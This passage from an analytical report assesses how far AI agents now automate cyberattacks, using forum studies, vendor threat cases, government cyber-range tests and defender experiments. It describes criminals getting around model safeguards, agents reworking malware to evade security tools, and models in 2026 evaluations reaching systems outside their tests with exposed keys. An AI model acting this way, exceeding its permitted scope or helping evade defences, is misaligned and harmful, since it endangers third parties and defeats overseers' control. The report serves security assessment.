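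Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar imbalance on Dread, a large forum on the anonymous Tor network. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Only 0.30% contained one, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The communities for attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions in total. Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of the content mentioned AI, although Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge.

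The 0.30% also understates recent interest, because the data start in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after the release. Mentions also don't reliably measure use, since few people would mention a model each time it corrected their code.

All three studies measure what criminals discuss, and a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues, who studied only open forums, acknowledge this but argue that successful methods normally produce a second market in tools, services and tutorials, which they would expect to see. This argument is persuasive for the small-time criminals on these forums, but much less so for spies or closed ransomware groups, who have no need to sell their methods there.

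Google's John Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". His claim is broadly compatible with the forum studies, because nearly every attacker may use a model for something while few gain much from it.

The forum evidence is harder to reconcile with RAND's second study, in which an agent solved challenges that had defeated most people. Safeguards may explain part of the difference. Hughes and colleagues found that since 2024 forum members had struggled to find ways around them that worked for more than a week or so. Beginners may also need time to move from chatbots to agents, and solving a training challenge is very different from committing a profitable crime.

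### Have lone attackers caught up with states?

Anthropic draws a much bolder conclusion from its own cases, arguing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individuals and well-resourced state operations. It also argues that investigators can no longer assume that a state is behind a sophisticated attack. It cites a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each attacked many victims in ways that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

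The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, is the best example. This one person targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026, using agents for reconnaissance and code review. The hacktivist broke into websites with the WordPress exploit described earlier and also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Such a campaign would plausibly once have needed a team, but Anthropic doesn't show what this person could do before using language models, and skilled individuals broke into large organisations long before these models existed.

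Another case suggests that the gap has narrowed more in how much work an attacker can do than in what an attacker can reach. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used a trick that had worked on one AI vendor to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. Few people could have done that by hand. The criminal's real aim was to access an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen different approaches failed.

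State services also have advantages that a model doesn't provide, such as informants, legal protection at home and the budget to pursue one target for years. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's finding as the end of the "skill advantage" that state hackers had over lone criminals, but the cases offer little evidence about these other advantages.

States can use the same models. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations can achieve strategically, and that AI will ease this shortage. If a lone attacker and a state team both become five times as productive, the lone attacker can do things that used to require a team, but the state keeps the same relative lead.

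## Steps that still resist automation

Even attackers with good agents do some of the work themselves. Models can't do some steps at all, and they fail at others too often to be useful. A model would probably do fine on some other steps, but attackers don't want it to decide alone when a mistake could lose them money or get them arrested.

Reports of real attacks rarely show which of these applies. GTG-1002's operators may have insisted on approving the main steps because Claude made up findings, or because spies prefer to stay in control. It is equally unclear why the banned users seldom asked Claude for help with lateral movement. Tests are more informative because researchers can let a model try every step without serious consequences if it fails.

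### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising and measuring attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security.

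In both ranges, the model starts with network access and works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run on that budget costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed |
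|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
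| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Each model made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between three and six completed runs could be chance. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the whole simulation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so some of the failures were partly due to the token limit.

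A long attack punishes small weaknesses. If every step had the same chance of success and the model could not retry, the chance of finishing would be:

Chance of finishing = (chance of completing each step)³²

A model that completes 96.3% of steps would then finish three runs in ten, and one that completes 98.4% would finish six in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents retry, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model can go from usually failing to usually succeeding without becoming much better at any one step.

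### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way through its earlier ranges, but not through this one.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range's defences. The company's corporate, management and research departments have separate systems of Windows accounts. Its administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and AISI told them only that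 goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of that result. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

In AISI's ranges, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not previously seen models do original security research there. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range took five months to build, so Thesis9 also corrects the popular claim that an Astra model did in five hours what had taken people five months. Nobody has published how long human attackers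 would need to get through the range.

Several conditions made the range easier for the models than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so they started much as if they were already inside the network, but without passwords. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked badly in the simulation. In the next version of the range, AISI will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

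AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so an OpenAI customer could not simply repeat the attack. That protection may not last, because the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Zero Energy removes one of the better arguments for human involvement, which was that models could follow a planted route through a well-built network but couldn't find their own. The NCSC still warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though it thinks the newest models could probably compromise some British company networks.

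### What a range leaves out

No security team watched Zero Energy or the earlier ranges. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive software and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. A model in such a test has no reason to avoid detection, so its noisy behaviour doesn't show whether it could.

The networks are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or forgotten servers from past acquisitions. Their absence makes the network easier to explore but also removes the places where intruders most often find an opening. We can't tell from the models' success there how they would perform against a company that runs mostly on cloud services, as many now do.

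Security evaluations in summer 2026 produced some unplanned evidence from real systems. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). So models can handle systems that weren't built to test them, at least when those systems have simple weaknesses.

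A range also has a definite end, because obtaining the administrator's secret value signals to both the model and the researchers that the task is complete. There is no such signal for a spy trying to learn what a ministry will do next year, or for an extortionist deciding whether a victim could pay $500,000.

### Tests with live defenders

Two experiments used AI to add the missing defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put attacking and defending agents on several simulated networks, most with two to 30 machines. Depending on the network, the attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts without defenders and 0% to 55% with them.

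In a military scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 lost none of its 15 machines in 48 minutes. It did less well on a company network, where it tripled the time attackers needed and cut the number of machines they compromised by 45%. On one set of smaller networks, the best defenders kept attackers from reaching any target for as little as $1.31 a session.

*ZERO-APT* (2026) tested attackers against defenders of different strength. When the defender detected only 3.3% of malicious activity, both a specialised attack system and the general coding agent Claude Code succeeded 94% of the time. Success fell when the defender detected about half of it. In the two hardest of the five scenarios, the specialised system succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts in one and 6 of 20 in the other, and Claude Code's overall success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than the specialised system's. The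 better defender also raised far fewer false alarms, so it wasn't stopping attackers just by blocking everything.

Both experiments used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which might do better against the same defenders. Defending a simulation is also easier than defending a company, because mistakes in a simulation don't disrupt anyone's work. At the glassware firm, an AI that locked the wrong account could stop the purchasing clerk from ordering materials for a day. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that autonomous defence is too immature to rely on.

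Monitoring mattered most in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Attackers moved between machines with valid credentials, which a defender can catch only by noticing unusual use. A firm that keeps no useful logs would therefore gain little from a capable defending agent. The experiments show what good live defence can do, but many firms don't have that kind of defence.

### Staying unnoticed for months

A criminal who copies a database overnight may not care if an alarm goes off at three in the morning. Spies often want to read a ministry's email for a year, so a single alarm can ruin their work. If every action has the same small chance *q* of alerting a defender, and the alerts are independent, then:

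Chance of staying unnoticed after *n* actions = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Agents often get results by trying many things, which makes them easier to notice. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, a patient intruder who takes 100 actions goes unnoticed 90% of the time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of going unnoticed, and one that takes 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

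Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains the best evidence that evasion is still difficult for language models. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, and its average success on long attack scenarios was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. But on tests of evasion, Astra scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

Observations of real attacks are consistent with this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found in November 2026 that the public frameworks attackers were using were noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth. Some of the noise may come from the tools' design, because their developers made them for penetration testing, where the client usually knows about the test and speed matters more than stealth.

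Some evidence points the other way. A score of 52% is far from zero, GTG-20006's agents reworked its malware until security products no longer detected it, and the Astra models got through Zero Energy with security software running. But hiding an intrusion from people who may investigate at any time takes much more than hiding a file from a scanner, and the longest median run in Zero Energy lasted less than two days.

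Few tests include cleaning up after an attack. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) has two scenarios in which the agent must restore the system or remove what it left behind, but tested no model newer than late 2025. Long-term stealth is still mainly a technical obstacle, which models can overcome but not reliably. Attackers can partly avoid it by having a person maintain hidden access and running agents in short bursts.

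### Complicated permissions

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that leading models "struggle to navigate complex enterprise authorization logic", meaning the rules that decide who may do what in a company's systems. Google made the remark in passing, in a discussion of how models find flaws in code, and gave no test results for it, so it is weak evidence for why models are little used in lateral movement.

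This difficulty arises in networks too. The glassware clerk might be able to edit a folder that a warehouse program reads, and that program might run with administrator rights. Each permission seems reasonable by itself, but together they could give an intruder control of the server. A large company has thousands of accounts and many forgotten exceptions, so even its administrators may not know what a given account can reach.

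Models have since done well at this kind of puzzle. AISI describes a cloud misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data and running programs, but only by combining five independent steps. One model found all five for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In Zero Energy, the Astra models reached the research department even though its accounts were separate from those of the other departments. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also used Claude to get from a stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

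Google's remark is a poor description of the best models in December, though it may have been fair for most models in May. The remaining obstacle is technical. Zero Energy had no cloud accounts and none of the clutter that builds up over years, and AISI's five-step chain is one success in one system. A model might also misread an unwritten rule, such as an agreement that nobody changes the payment system on Fridays. Such a mistake would matter less for gaining access than for using it unnoticed.

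### Industrial equipment

Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range in April. AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial systems. It had got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack the machinery. The newer version completed the range a month later, so the April result is out of date.

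The model was also unreliable, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and Cooling Tower was undefended. A real plant is harder to learn about in advance. Two factories may use the same controller for different purposes, and an attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to know what the connected machine does and which safety systems would activate. A model can read manuals quickly, but the plant's own drawings may not be public. It also can't experiment safely, since a wrong command might shut down the line and alert staff.

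The obstacle is therefore partly technical and partly organisational. A state that can obtain the drawings, buy similar equipment and employ an engineer has solved much of the problem, with or without AI. An attacker who only wants to stop production may not need to tamper with the machinery, as the glassware group showed when it encrypted the order system.

British officials expect the technical part to get easier. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement from November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. This would affect industrial equipment more than most technology, because it often stays in use for decades.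 These forecasts concern known flaws in neglected systems more than carefully planned sabotage.

### Choosing targets and judging stolen data

People chose the targets in almost every case described in detail so far, including that of GTG-1002. A model could easily list the 50 largest drone-parts makers in Europe, and could rank them by revenue or number of exposed servers. It is less likely to have information showing that a spy service already has an informant at one of them, or that attacking another would upset a diplomatic negotiation. An operator who could explain this might not want to type it into a company's chatbot.

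BOSSAI's agents skipped a Honduran military base, a more ordinary mistake that better instructions might have prevented. For spies, the obstacle to automating the choice of targets is mostly organisational, because the choice depends on secrets and priorities that the model doesn't have and on who takes the blame for a bad target.

Many criminals hardly need to choose their targets. In the campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours, the agents scanned widely and took what they found. Attackers who will break into any vulnerable system have already automated target selection, and did so with ordinary scanners before language models existed. The choice is harder after the break-ins, when an attacker has access to, say, 300 companies but only has time to extort ten.

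Models already do much of the sorting of stolen data, as they did for GTG-20006, but someone who knows the subject still has to check the result.

This is worse when valuable documents are rare. Suppose thieves take a million documents, of which 100 are valuable, and a model recognises 90% of the valuable ones but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 valuable documents and 9,999 worthless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is valuable. The model still helps a great deal, because a person now has to read about 10,000 documents instead of a million. But the thieves still need that person, and they will never see the ten valuable documents the model missed.

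A better model would flag fewer worthless documents, and a second model could check the first one's choices, but neither step would reveal what the thieves' customers already have. An intelligence service might gain nothing from a genuine secret it learned last year. An extortionist has an easier job, because medical records and payroll files are embarrassing to nearly any victim.

### Ransom negotiations and money laundering

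Chismon opened his argument about attack and defence with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. The maxim fits breaking into a server well, but it fits getting paid for the attack much less well.

In the August 2025 extortion case, Claude analysed victims' finances, helped set the amounts demanded and wrote the ransom notes. Negotiation is also mostly text, and a model can reply at any hour in the victim's language. Nothing in that case suggests that current models cannot bargain, but Anthropic did not describe Claude negotiating by itself, and the PromptLock prototype did not include negotiation.

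Attackers would have reason to be reluctant to let an agent negotiate a ransom. The agent might accept $50,000 from a victim who would have paid $500,000, and the other side can write messages designed to mislead it. The victim also has to believe that paying will help. JADEPUFFER's agent demanded Bitcoin for data that it had probably made unrecoverable, and victims who hear of such cases have less reason to pay the next group. A better model would solve only some of these problems, which are mainly about trust and reputation.

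Laundering is even less technical. To turn stolen money into money they can spend, criminals need accounts in other people's names, businesses that ask few questions and people willing to collect cash. A model can draft a convincing company description or track hundreds of transfers, but it can't go to a bank in person or stop an accomplice from keeping the money. An exchange can also freeze an account, even if the transfers were cleverly planned.

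The forum studies described earlier fit this. AI hardly came up in the money-laundering communities, though launderers may talk less about their methods than hackers do. If agents let a group rob ten times as many firms but its launderers can handle only twice as much money, its income will at most double.

### A supposed theft from a cryptocurrency exchange

Suppose that a state hacking group spends months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. It invites the exchange's employees to fake job interviews and uses what it learns to get into the network. Once inside, it hijacks an AI tool belonging to the exchange and steals $1 billion.

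The group could do all of this without a model of its own. It might still use one to research salaries and write messages, as North Korean groups have done with Gemini. This would leave little trace in the exchange's records.

Even with that help, a sham interview takes as long as the victim needs to reply, find time for it and begin to trust the interviewer. A model could let attackers hold more of these conversations at once, but it would do little to shorten each one.

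An attacker who hijacks a company's AI tool may gain the tool's access to company systems without having to work out the permissions one by one. Companies that connect more agents to their systems may therefore be removing some of the obstacles attackers still face.

The group would take the money directly, so it would not have to negotiate, but it would still have to launder the money. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually recorded publicly, and investigators and exchanges watch for stolen funds. If the thieves could safely move $2 million a day, moving $1 billion would take 500 days. A state can wait that long and protect the people doing the work, but a lone criminal with the same agents could not.
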